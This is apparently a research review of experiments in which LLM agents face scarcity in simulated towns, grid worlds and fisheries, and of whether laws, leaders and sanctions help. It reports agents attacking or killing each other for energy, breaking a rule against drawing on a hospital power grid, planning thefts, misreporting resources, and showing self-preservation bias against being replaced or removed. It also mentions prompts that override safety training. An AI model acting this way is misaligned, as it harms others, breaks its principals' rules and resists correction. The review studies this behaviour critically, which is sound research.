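Violence also predicts survival poorly. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Agents died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived without committing a crime. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, although they committed crimes throughout. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents attacked each other, set fires and were all dead within four days, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any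 crimes and also all died. These results come from one representative run per model, and the researchers didn't vary scarcity.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami's grid world is based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. Each food source gives an agent 50 units of energy, and producing an offspring uses 150. In a test where food was plentiful and agents could not share or attack, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps.

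In a longer test where agents could share or attack, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents also attacked, so some models were aggressive even when food was available.

To create extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy, on a grid that never had any food. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, and one that killed the other and took its energy could last about 20 more. An attack therefore only transferred the remaining time from one agent to the other, but the agents could see too little of the grid to know there was no food.

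The table shows the number of trials in which agents attacked or shared. The researchers don't state the total number of trials, but their percentages imply six for each model and prompt. In the last two columns, the prompt contained one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
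| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The headline attack rate of over 80 percent comes from only five trials with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, which doesn't fit Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. The experiment also had no matching trial in which the same two agents had plenty of food, so it can't show how much of the aggression came from scarcity.

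In another test, agents were told to collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, nearly all the models complied every time. When the route crossed a poison zone and the prompt included a warning that stepping on it would soon kill them, compliance fell to 33 percent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still complied in every trial.

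Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure could also have refused to enter, since dying would prevent it from collecting the treasure. The three models that always complied got only about 7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison stopped them before they reached the treasure.

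### Food that nobody ate

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated an isolated town with a robot, its human owner and another human. An LLM controlled the robot and, by default, GPT-4o controlled both human characters, so no people took part. Each character started with 15 units of food, which never regrew, and needed 3 units a day to stay healthy. The prompt said that avoiding death was always the top priority and that robbing or stealing was a way to take other people's food.

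Robots running DeepSeek-R1 committed an average of 4.3 ethical violations per run, mostly spying on the others. The average was 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.3 for o4-mini, and zero for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, with three runs per model. No robot stole food or killed anyone.

The robots also died early. The 15 units of food should have lasted five days, but GPT-4o's robots survived for an average of two and died with 12 units uneaten. They starved from failing to eat rather than from a lack of food. The violations therefore show how models behaved when their prompt described a shortage that had not yet begun to affect them.

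In a separate test, the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the other human with 100. The researchers recorded only the robot's plan for the first day. Ten plans by DeepSeek-R1 contained 36 violations, including 17 planned thefts, and ten by o4-mini contained two. When Chen and colleagues added a prompt encouraging ethical behaviour, the violations disappeared. Prompts designed to override the models' safety training raised the count from zero to between 181 and 244 in all four models tested. But the town had 110 units of food in total, so this test was about inequality as much as scarcity, and it didn't show whether the robot would carry out its plans.

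### Paying for every token

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), each agent has a reserve of energy and loses some for every token, or piece of text, it generates. Larger models lose more per token. Agents earn energy by correctly answering test questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and those who correctly answer the same question split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

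The researchers used five small models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters and ran each condition five times for 30 rounds. They told agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. To create scarcity, they cut the number of questions, which they call jobs, from 12 to 6 per round.

With the selfish goal, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run, whether there were 12 jobs or 6. The two larger models always ran out. Qwen3-8B lasted an average of 14 rounds with 12 jobs and 9 with 6, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted an average of 5 rounds with 12 jobs and 7 with 6, but the number of rounds varied a lot between runs.

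The shortage was mild, because there were still six jobs per round and the five agents could attempt at most five. Agents could interfere with each other, but taking a job didn't reduce the supply in later rounds, because new jobs appeared regardless of what the agents had done before.

Changing the goal had a much clearer effect. Agents with the selfish goal never donated at either level of scarcity. With the group goal, the small model Gemma4-E4B donated on 29 percent of its turns when there were 12 jobs and 24 percent when there were 6. It never ran out under the selfish goal, but under the group goal it ran out in two of five runs with 12 jobs and three of five with 6.

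These donations probably worked against the agents' goal of maximising the group's total energy. With 12 jobs, nearly all the donations went to the two larger models, which earned back only 0.36 to 0.45 units for each unit they spent, so reviving them tended to reduce the total.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents use 10 units of energy to sabotage a job, so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only with the selfish goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage used up an agent's turn and brought it no energy. Agents with the selfish goal were more likely to advise several others to attempt the same job, which would have made them split the reward. That could have been poor planning rather than an attempt to hurt them.

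### Earlier simulations

Survival pressure can also appear to produce order. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used nine GPT-3.5 agents to simulate the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a violent "state of nature" by submitting to a ruler. Each agent had land and a little food, ate 1 unit a day, and could farm, trade, rob or donate. An agent facing robbery could resist or permanently submit to the robber in return for protection.

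In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. Agents never donated anything, but their other actions changed after they had all submitted. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 to 4 percent of actions, while farming rose from 48 to 74 percent and trade from 13 to 23 percent.

The rules made this outcome likely. Agents could not withdraw their submission, and an agent who submitted brought all its subordinates along, so the number of independent groups could only fall. The prompt also told agents that they were self-centred, that ethics did not restrain them, and that they should rob if they had less than 1 unit of food, so they refused to donate.

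Food was not very scarce, either. A day's farming produced a random amount of food between zero and the number of units of land the agent held. With its initial 10 units of land, an agent produced 5 units of food a day on average, five times what it needed. Dai and colleagues didn't vary this supply, so their results don't show that scarcity caused either the robberies or the peace that followed.

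*ALYMPICS* (2023) varied scarcity in a game where LLM agents bid for the resource they needed to survive. When there was less of it, fewer agents survived and the winning bids were higher. But self-interested bidders would also pay more when supply falls, and paying more for a resource is different from taking more of it.

### Is there a survival instinct?

Masumori and Ikegami argue that human writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, and that models pick up this reasoning when they learn to predict the text. Their prompt never told agents to survive, yet the agents found food, several models avoided poison, and some killed for energy. In preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference.

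Still, a prompt can suggest a goal without stating one. This prompt included a warning that agents would die without energy, details of their age, parent and descendants, and a request for their "thoughts and feelings". A model that continued it as a story about a living creature would probably try to keep the creature alive. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

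Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less with the "game" sentence in the prompt because it no longer took the threat seriously, and that its earlier attacks therefore reflected a genuine instinct. But the sentence may instead have given the model a different character to play. With six trials per prompt, the drop from five attacks to one could also be chance. By a standard test, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the sentence had no effect.

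*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) takes a sceptical view, attributing models' language of self-preservation to human writing about survival and not to any self that the model wants to protect. In its experiments, longer prompts increased this language in 10 of 12 models, and more restrictive prompts reduced it in most. Masumori and Ikegami also trace survival behaviour to human writing about survival, so the disagreement is partly about whether a habit learned from text should be called an instinct.

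*Survive at All Costs* (2026) gave models a role and a scenario with two choices, then asked for both the "superficial thoughts" they would show users and their "true inner thoughts". Asking for both invites a dramatic answer, because it suggests a character with something to hide.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which checks whether a model's advice changes when its own existence is at stake. The model chooses between an existing AI system and a possible replacement twice, with the same performance figures, playing the existing system once and the replacement once. It shows bias if it recommends keeping the existing system only when it plays that role. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 percent better. The test rules out a general preference for old or new systems as the explanation, but a model might still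 defend itself because characters in its position usually do.

The evidence that LLM agents have a survival instinct is weak, if "instinct" means a drive that persists when the story and the goal change. Three models walked into poison whenever they were told to fetch the treasure, and when Gemma4-E4B's goal was to help the group, it gave away energy until it shut down. "Survival behaviour under certain prompts" is a safer description. An agent that robs others while role-playing a desperate survivor does as much damage as one with a survival instinct, but a developer may be able to stop it by rewriting the prompt.

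### A battery that agents share

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, came closest to combining survival with a common pool. They ran each of 11 models ten times at each of three levels of scarcity. In each run, four copies of a model each needed 12.5 units of power to survive 13 turns. They could draw from a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The prompt made survival their primary goal but forbade using the grid because it powered hospitals and homes.

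Agents started with 30, 15 or 10 units of power each, and the battery held as much as one agent started with. Only those who started with 10 needed more, and taking 2.5 units each from the battery would have saved all four. The table shows how often each group used the forbidden grid, for seven of the models.

| | Start with 30 | Start with 15 | Start with 10 | Survived when starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
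| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |

The four heaviest users of the grid used it more when they had less power, but more than half of the increase came between 30 and 15 units, when nobody's survival was at risk. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this. One agent with 13 units wrote, "I need to secure more power to survive the next 11 turns", although each turn used only 1 unit. Under the worst scarcity, adding a few sentences to the prompt about guilt and connection reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 36.0 to 8.5 uses per run, a much larger change than scarcity had caused.

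Mohammadi and Yavari don't report harvests from the battery separately, but the harvests can be calculated from the total power each group acquired. Groups running ten of the 11 models emptied the battery even when each agent started with 30 units and needed nothing from it. Groups running any of the 11 models emptied it in the other two conditions. For the ten models that emptied it in all three conditions, the average harvest per agent fell from 7.5 units in the most plentiful condition to 2.5 in the scarcest only because the battery was smaller.

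Under the worst scarcity, agents in the groups that rarely used the grid died because their group divided the battery badly. An agent could draw up to 5 units in one turn, and two agents who each drew 5 left nothing for the other two, which would explain why only about half of the Claude agents survived. Taking 5 units gained them nothing, since 2.5 were enough, and agents with spare power almost never gave any away.

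The battery did not recharge, so the experiment shows whether agents can divide a fixed supply, as in the request game, but not whether they would preserve a renewable one such as a fishery. It also shows that an agent can respect a rule against harming outsiders and still take more than its share from its own group. To find out whether the threat of elimination changes harvesting, researchers would have to run the same renewable pool with and without that threat. Rehm's fishery, where fish regrow and agents can starve, covers only the condition with the threat.

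## Do communication, rules and sanctions help LLM groups under scarcity?

LLM agents that could make their own binding laws managed a plentiful fishery better, but the laws made almost no difference once fish became scarce. Only two studies here, including this one, varied both the level of resources and the group's means of governing them. Experiments with elected leaders, unequal power and sanctions found large effects, but each tested only one level of resources.

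### Agents that write their own laws

In the fishery Rehm designed, agents first harvest and then discuss what to do. Each may then propose a law, written as a short computer program. Software tests the law on a copy of the game and returns it to the agent that proposed it for correction if it breaks the game's rules. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and decide by majority vote whether to pass it. A law that passes runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. It can limit harvests, set penalties, move savings between agents and a shared treasury, or remove agents from the game. If an agent exceeds a harvest limit, the program takes away the excess by default.

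Groups in the comparison condition could talk but not make laws. The experiment therefore tests what binding rules add to communication, which had already reduced overuse in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

The five agents need 7 units each per round, or 35 in total. The sustainable yield is half the lake's capacity, which starts at 100. The yield stays at 50 in the first setting, but capacity falls by up to 15 per round in the other two, reducing the yield to 32.5 in the second and 28 in the third. A group that harvested half the capacity every round would collect 420 units over twelve rounds in the second setting, exactly what the five agents need. In the third it would collect 379.5, or 40.5 too few.

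Rehm tested eight models from four companies in self-play, with five runs per model, or 40 runs in total, in each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted twelve rounds without starvation, even if the group voted members out.

| | Yield stays at 50 | Yield falls to 32.5 | Yield falls to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs without laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful runs with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
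| Average rounds completed without laws | 9.97 | 7.40 | 7.47 |
| Average rounds completed with laws | 11.05 | 8.57 | 8.10 |
| Rounds with overharvesting, without laws | 20.8% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rounds with overharvesting, with laws | 19.8% | 53.1% | 57.7% |

The gain in the plentiful setting was nine more successful runs out of 40. It is statistically significant on its own (p = .035) but not after correcting for the study's six main comparisons (p = .211). Four of the nine came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes to four out of five. In the second setting, laws kept the fishery going for about one more round but saved no additional groups.

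### Greed or arithmetic?

Without laws, groups overharvested in 21 percent of rounds in the plentiful setting and in more than half of rounds in the other two. Rehm counts a round as overharvested if the group takes more than half the lake's current capacity. A group that takes the 35 units it needs never exceeds that limit in the plentiful setting, but always does once the yield has fallen to 32.5 or 28. The higher rates therefore don't necessarily mean that scarcity made the agents greedier.

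GPT-5.4 Mini's groups behaved almost exactly like this. In the plentiful setting, they harvested an average of 35 units per round, never overharvested and always succeeded. In the second setting, they again averaged about 35 units per round, but this now counted as overharvesting half the time, and every run ended after eight rounds. In the third setting, every run ended after seven rounds. Laws did not change these survival times, even though the agents passed four fifths of the laws they proposed.

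Rehm's figures imply that the average group without laws harvested about 40 units per round in the first setting, 36 in the second and 33 in the third. Compared with the first setting, harvests fell by roughly 11 and 17 percent, while the sustainable yield eventually fell by 35 and 44 percent. Harvests fell partly because some lakes had too few fish left to take. There is no sign that scarcity made the average group harvest more. Most of the rise in overharvesting seems to have occurred because the sustainable limit fell while need stayed fixed.

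The measure also exaggerates overharvesting while the lake is shrinking. If capacity is about to fall from 100 to 85, a group has to leave only 42.5 units for the lake to refill, so it can safely take 57.5. But the measure counts anything above 50 as overharvesting.

Results from two models are reasons to interpret the average with care. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups without laws overharvested in every round of the plentiful setting, so scarcity can't have caused their habit of overharvesting. Mistral Large 3's groups never overharvested there, and their lake always lasted, but so many agents starved that on average only 1.6 of the five were alive at the end.

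Scarcity did change which laws could work. Limits on harvests made up nearly half of all proposals. In the plentiful setting, a limit of 10 units per agent protects the lake and leaves everyone enough to eat. But the software rejects any limit that would leave an agent with less than 7 units, counting its savings. Five agents without savings therefore cannot pass a law that limits their total harvest to less than 35 units, which is too much for either of the shrunken lakes.

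The agents were about equally willing to accept limits in all three settings. They passed 35 percent of proposed harvest limits in the plentiful setting, 38 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. They also proposed laws at almost the same rate, about two per round. Self-government stopped helping mainly because the laws that agents tended to pass could no longer solve the problem.

### Laws that remove a member

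In the hardest setting, the group falls short by 40.5 units. Each absent agent saves 7 units per round, so one departure makes up the shortfall if it comes at least six rounds before the end. The agents seem to have understood that someone might have to leave, because they proposed 147 laws in this setting that could remove members, but they passed five of them.

Most of these proposals (118) would have removed at least one agent immediately, so the list of effects included the names of the agents who would leave. Only two of the 118 passed. Agents who would have had to leave voted yes 6 percent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes 18 percent of the time. Self-interest explains the low support in the first group better than in the second.

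Voters also had good reason to object to many of the proposals, because 91 of the 118 would have removed two or more agents, and one departure is enough if it comes early and the lake is healthy. But voters also rejected nearly all the proposals to remove a single agent, so excessive removals were not the main reason proposals failed.

Only one of those 91 laws passed. It removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it. Three of the four removed agents voted for it, and it produced the only successful run in this condition. The program was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had started together, so it kept the first agent on the list.

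Agents usually wrote removal laws without naming anyone, then learned from the test whom the law would select. In the hardest setting, across the groups that voted on laws and did not use extended reasoning, agents supported their own proposal 66 percent of the time when it selected only others, but 19 percent of the time when it selected them.

Removal laws passed more often if they would take effect later. To test whether the delay itself mattered, Rehm changed one threshold in a law from one of the games. In one version, the law removed an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. In the other, the removal would happen in a later round, and the ballot listed no immediate effects. Voters approved the first version 8 percent of the time and the second 55 percent.

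Two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version with the usual summary mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most had noticed it. Showing voters the program's full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions, to 4 and 35 percent, but left a large gap between them.

In a follow-up, both naming the agent to be removed and delaying the removal affected the vote. An immediate removal passed 15 percent of the time when the ballot said only that one agent would leave, and 9 percent when it named the agent. A delayed removal passed 33 percent of the time when the ballot named the agent. Naming the agent in a delayed removal lowered approval by 39 percentage points among voters who would have to leave themselves, but by only about 6 points among the others.

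Part of the preference for delay may be reasonable, because a delayed removal may never happen. Agents passed 66 such laws across all the games, but only 24 of them came in runs that later removed a member. Of the 31 laws that named someone, 28 came in such runs. But uncertainty can't explain why 33 percent accepted a delayed removal of a named agent when only 8 percent accepted an immediate one.

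Agents did respond to scarcity when the prompt told them how much the lake could supply. In a separate set of single votes, Rehm gave models this figure and asked whether one named agent should leave immediately. The models accepted their own removal 4 percent of the time when fish were plentiful, 8 percent when there was just enough for everyone, and 34 percent when there was enough for only four. This change is sensible, since leaving helps nobody when there is enough for all.

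A short note in the prompt had an even larger effect. When there was enough for only four, a note praising communal duty raised the rate at which models accepted their own removal to 91 percent, and a note recommending self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. The models played no game before or after voting, so the votes are better evidence of what models say they would accept than of what they would do in a game with long-term consequences.

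### A reserve, more reasoning or a single ruler

Rehm tried three changes in the hardest setting. Some groups started with 100 units in their treasury, some used extended reasoning, and some had a dictator who could pass laws without a vote. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| | Successful runs | Removal laws passed | Average survivors when the fishery lasted 12 rounds |
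|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-government | 2.5% | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
| Starting reserve | 27.5% | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |

The reserve and extended reasoning were equally successful by the main measure, but ten of the eleven successes with a reserve kept all five agents in the game, while every success with extended reasoning involved removing agents. The reserve is therefore the better option if keeping the agents matters as well as preserving the lake.

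A reserve of 100 units is more than twice the shortfall, so careful groups could now solve a problem that had been impossible. Agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and 29 of 40 groups failed. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, and the other five models in none. Groups overharvested as often with the reserve as without it.

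Extended reasoning helped most models, partly because agents became much more willing to pass laws of every kind. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents had never proposed a removal without extended reasoning, but with it they proposed five, passed all of them, and succeeded in three of five runs. Extended reasoning hurt Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose groups lasted 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 10.4 without it.

The vote was not the only obstacle to success. Dictators passed every removal law they wrote, yet only six of their 40 runs succeeded, four of them with Qwen 3.5 122B. The improvement over ordinary self-government was not statistically significant. The timing of removals may be one reason so few runs succeeded. Across Rehm's games, all seven runs that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six that waited until the seventh round or later. The groups that acted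 early may have been better managed anyway, but removing a member early also has an arithmetic advantage.

### Norms and punishment in rich and poor lakes

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* is the other study that varied both scarcity and institutions. Ten agents fish in a lake that holds up to 300 units and regrows at a rate of 0.2 (poor) or 0.6 (rich). The logistic growth formula gives a largest sustainable harvest of 15 units per round in the poor lake and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent. An agent that needs more than 1.5 units per round can't survive indefinitely on an equal share of the poor lake, however well the group governs itself.

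Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, but the prompt doesn't explain how effort translates into harvests or how the fish stock regrows. Each agent also sees how others have done and may punish one of them by reducing that agent's accumulated payoff. Agents then propose community norms in ordinary language and vote on them. The winning norm appears in everyone's next prompt, but no software enforces it.

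The study tested seven models with agents whose starting instructions were selfish, altruistic or mixed. In the poor lake, three of the larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, lasted longer when their agents started out altruistic. The smaller models failed early whatever their instructions. In the rich lake, the smaller models often did better with selfish agents, because altruistic ones sometimes fished too little and starved.

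DeepSeek-R1 did best in the rich lake, often reaching the limit of 50 rounds. Its early norm recommended maximum effort, on the mistaken view that this would keep the lake full. By round 10 the recommended effort had fallen to 0.6, and later norms added penalties and support for poor villagers. GPT-4o's recommended effort fell more slowly, from 1.0 to 0.9 by round 10 and 0.6 by round 30.

To see which institution mattered, the researchers removed voting, information about others' success, or both for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds. Information alone hardly helped, at 17.6 rounds, while voting alone raised the average to 27.1. Groups that started out selfish lasted an average of 38.2 rounds with voting alone, which was longer than with both. An agent that sees others succeed by overharvesting can learn to overharvest too.

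These averages combine both lakes, so they show that voting helped but not whether it helped more under scarcity. They also don't show whether punishment helped, because agents could punish each other in every version.

The study's evidence on punishment comes from simpler simulated agents that use fixed rules, not a language model. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the lake emptied faster. Stronger penalties generally helped when the regrowth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75, a range that excludes the poor lake. If LLM agents behaved the same way, punishment would help least where regrowth is slowest. But the parameter list sets the cost of punishing at zero, so agents lack the usual reason to leave enforcement to others. The researchers also chose growth rates near the boundary between survival and collapse, where institutions were likely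 to matter.

Human experiments also give mixed evidence on whether institutions help under scarcity. Rehm's results are closer to those of Leibbrandt and Lynham, whose participants benefited most from voting when the pool was large, than to those of Gatiso and colleagues, who found that elections helped Ethiopian forest users under both scarcity and abundance. They match Leibbrandt and Lynham's only loosely, because people with a small pool had little to gain by voting to protect it, while Rehm's agents had much to gain. However, the law that could save most of the agents required at least one to leave, a choice that participants in neither human experiment faced.

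### Elected leaders and unchecked kings

In the remaining experiments, researchers changed who had authority or who could impose a penalty, but didn't compare scarce and plentiful resources.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the GovSim fishery. Four candidates, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, propose plans for managing the fish, and the other agents elect one candidate each round. The winner's plan guides the discussion and the next harvest, but every agent still chooses its own catch.

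Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders lasted 129 percent longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55 percent more in total. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the fishery lasted an average of 4.5 out of six rounds with elections and 1.9 without a leader.

The kind of leader mattered more than the election. Groups with a permanent leader who cared about the group's total lasted even longer, at 5.8 rounds, while those with a permanent competitive leader lasted only 1.1, less than groups with no leader. Elections helped largely because voters tended to reject competitive candidates. The candidates also fished, and the altruistic ones took very little, so some of the benefit may have come from their small catches rather than from the group following their plans.

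The fish population multiplied by a random factor between 1 (no regrowth) and 3 after each harvest, so these groups did experience poor rounds. But the published comparisons average over good and poor regrowth, so they can't show whether leaders were more useful after poor regrowth.

Authority has the opposite effect when it gives one agent more access to the resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of 120 dollars. Whatever they left doubled, up to the original amount. Each dollar taken was worth 33 cents to the agent who took it, while each dollar left was worth 25 cents to every agent. In one version, all four chose at the same time. In another, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" also chose last but could take everything that remained.

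Averaged over eleven models, the proportion of runs that lasted all twelve rounds was 35 percent lower with a boss than in groups of equals, and 73 percent lower with a king. It was 87 percent lower when the king could also misreport the size of the pool to the others. GPT-5's groups always lasted with a boss and never with a king. GPT-4o was an exception, as its groups always lasted with a boss or an honest king, but they lasted in only three of five runs when the king could lie.

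Most of these groups would have failed even if the models had known more about sustainable harvesting. When Borah tested the models separately, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 questions. But as king, it took 96 percent of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed within one round. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters hardly changed the results for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, so these two models were probably responding to the power itself rather than playing the role of a king.

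The agents could not talk to the king, punish it or vote it out. The leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' study had no such privileges and had to win the next election, so the two studies don't conflict. A leader can help a group coordinate by proposing a common limit, but an agent exempt from every limit can undo everyone else's restraint.

### Sanctions at ordinary resource levels

In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante rebuilt the investment-game experiments of Ostrom and colleagues with LLM agents and reproduced their central results on cooperation and sanctions. This suggests that talk and fines can affect models much as they affect people, although the models' training data may have included accounts of the original experiments.

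Talk seems to be a weak defence against an uncooperative agent. In the fishing game in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider emptied the lake within two to three rounds despite social pressure. A majority vote that immediately returned the offender's harvest to the lake improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return worked less well.

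One likely reason is that fish returned before the next round can still reproduce, while expelling an agent after the harvest does not undo the damage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it, so the need for formal enforcement may depend on the model. Returning the harvest repairs the lake when an agent has taken too much, but in Rehm's hardest setting it would starve an agent that took only the 7 units it needed.

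Agents that can choose sanctions may not do so, and may not cooperate under them if they do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a public goods game in which seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. The agents then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute.

Agents running Llama-3.3-70B almost always joined the group with sanctions and contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in the original human experiment. Agents running the reasoning model o1-mini joined it only 28 percent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. Those running o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting always joined it but contributed only 11 tokens. The o3-mini result suggests that a group can have sanctions available and still settle on a mediocre level of contribution.

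People in the human experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, so the group's total didn't change, while a punishment cost one token and destroyed three more. But rewards may not deter a determined free-rider, who can forgo them and keep the 20 tokens. Agents would also have less to give away in a shortage, so a group that relies on rewards might be unable to enforce cooperation when it most needs to. The experiment didn't test this, because every agent received a fresh supply of tokens for sanctions each round.

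The difference between reasoning models and other models may also no longer hold. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among LLM agents, found that recent models consistently acted selfishly in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. If that finding holds, developers can't rely on a model's tendency to cooperate to make up for weak rules, even before the resource becomes scarce.

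## What experiment would compare people and LLM agents fairly?

In a fair experiment, people and LLM agents would play the same game under the same imposed shortages, and researchers would compare how much each changed their harvests. None of the experiments described so far did this. Detecting a moderate difference between people and one model would take more than 100 groups per condition, but most of the LLM experiments ran each model only five or ten times.

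### Why the existing results don't line up

Regrowth slowed for both the Thai fishers and the LLM agents on the electricity reserve, but the experiments differed in other ways, any of which could make the fishers look more careful. The fishers could talk, unlike the agents, and had no substitute for fish, whereas the agents could buy power from the grid. Lindahl and colleagues counted the fish left after each harvest, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the reserve fell below its most productive level.

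The players' goals also differ. People in an experiment usually earn money and decide for themselves how much they care about the others. A prompt often sets this for an agent. In GovSim, as Curvo and colleagues describe it, each agent's own goals are to consume as much as possible and to survive.

Even an LLM experiment modelled on a human one may change the rules. Borah based the boss and king games on a human experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), but took the twelve rounds and the doubling pool from GovSim. The human results therefore can't show how people would have treated that pool.

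*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists fifteen studies that compare LLMs with people in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic prediction than people. Teo could rarely extract the size of the difference, partly because many of the human figures came from earlier literature. The list names no common-pool resource game.

### How closely models match human data

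*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 human datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and risky choices, and tests 45 models on them. A model scores 100 if it predicts exactly how people's answers divide, and 0 if it does no better than assuming every answer is equally likely. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A and 30 percent choose B. A 50–50 guess is off by 20 percentage points and scores 0. A model that predicts 62 percent for A is off by 8 and scores 60, while one that predicts 100 percent is off by 30 and scores −50.

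The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Models predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices between actions, and more reasoning did not help. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people disagreed most. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models did better, so current models may score higher.

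SimBench consists of single questions, so it can't show how a group develops over many rounds. Most of the leading models also answered with predicted percentages, which tests whether a model can forecast what people do, not whether it behaves like them when it plays.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small models in interactive games. In a public goods game, first-round contributions matched the human average for eight of the eleven models with enough data, but none matched by the tenth round. People's contributions usually fall over time, but seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start. The option to punish others raised contributions in the original human experiment but lowered them in four of nine models.

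Averages can also hide differences between individuals. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with LLM agents, using the same payoffs and networks of neighbours. They tried nine models and chose the one whose average cooperation was closest to people's, so some of the match comes from that choice. On one network, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. A fair comparison therefore has to include average cooperation, later rounds, the spread between players and their responses to others.

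### One game for people and agents

The fishery from *The Great Fish War* is a good starting point because its benchmarks are exact. Four players would share a lake that holds 1,000 tonnes of fish if nobody fishes. After each round, the game would have a 90 percent chance of continuing. Points would depend on the logarithm of the harvest, as before, but players would see them in a table instead of a formula. Each player could take between 1 tonne and 24 percent of the fish, so the group could never empty the lake.

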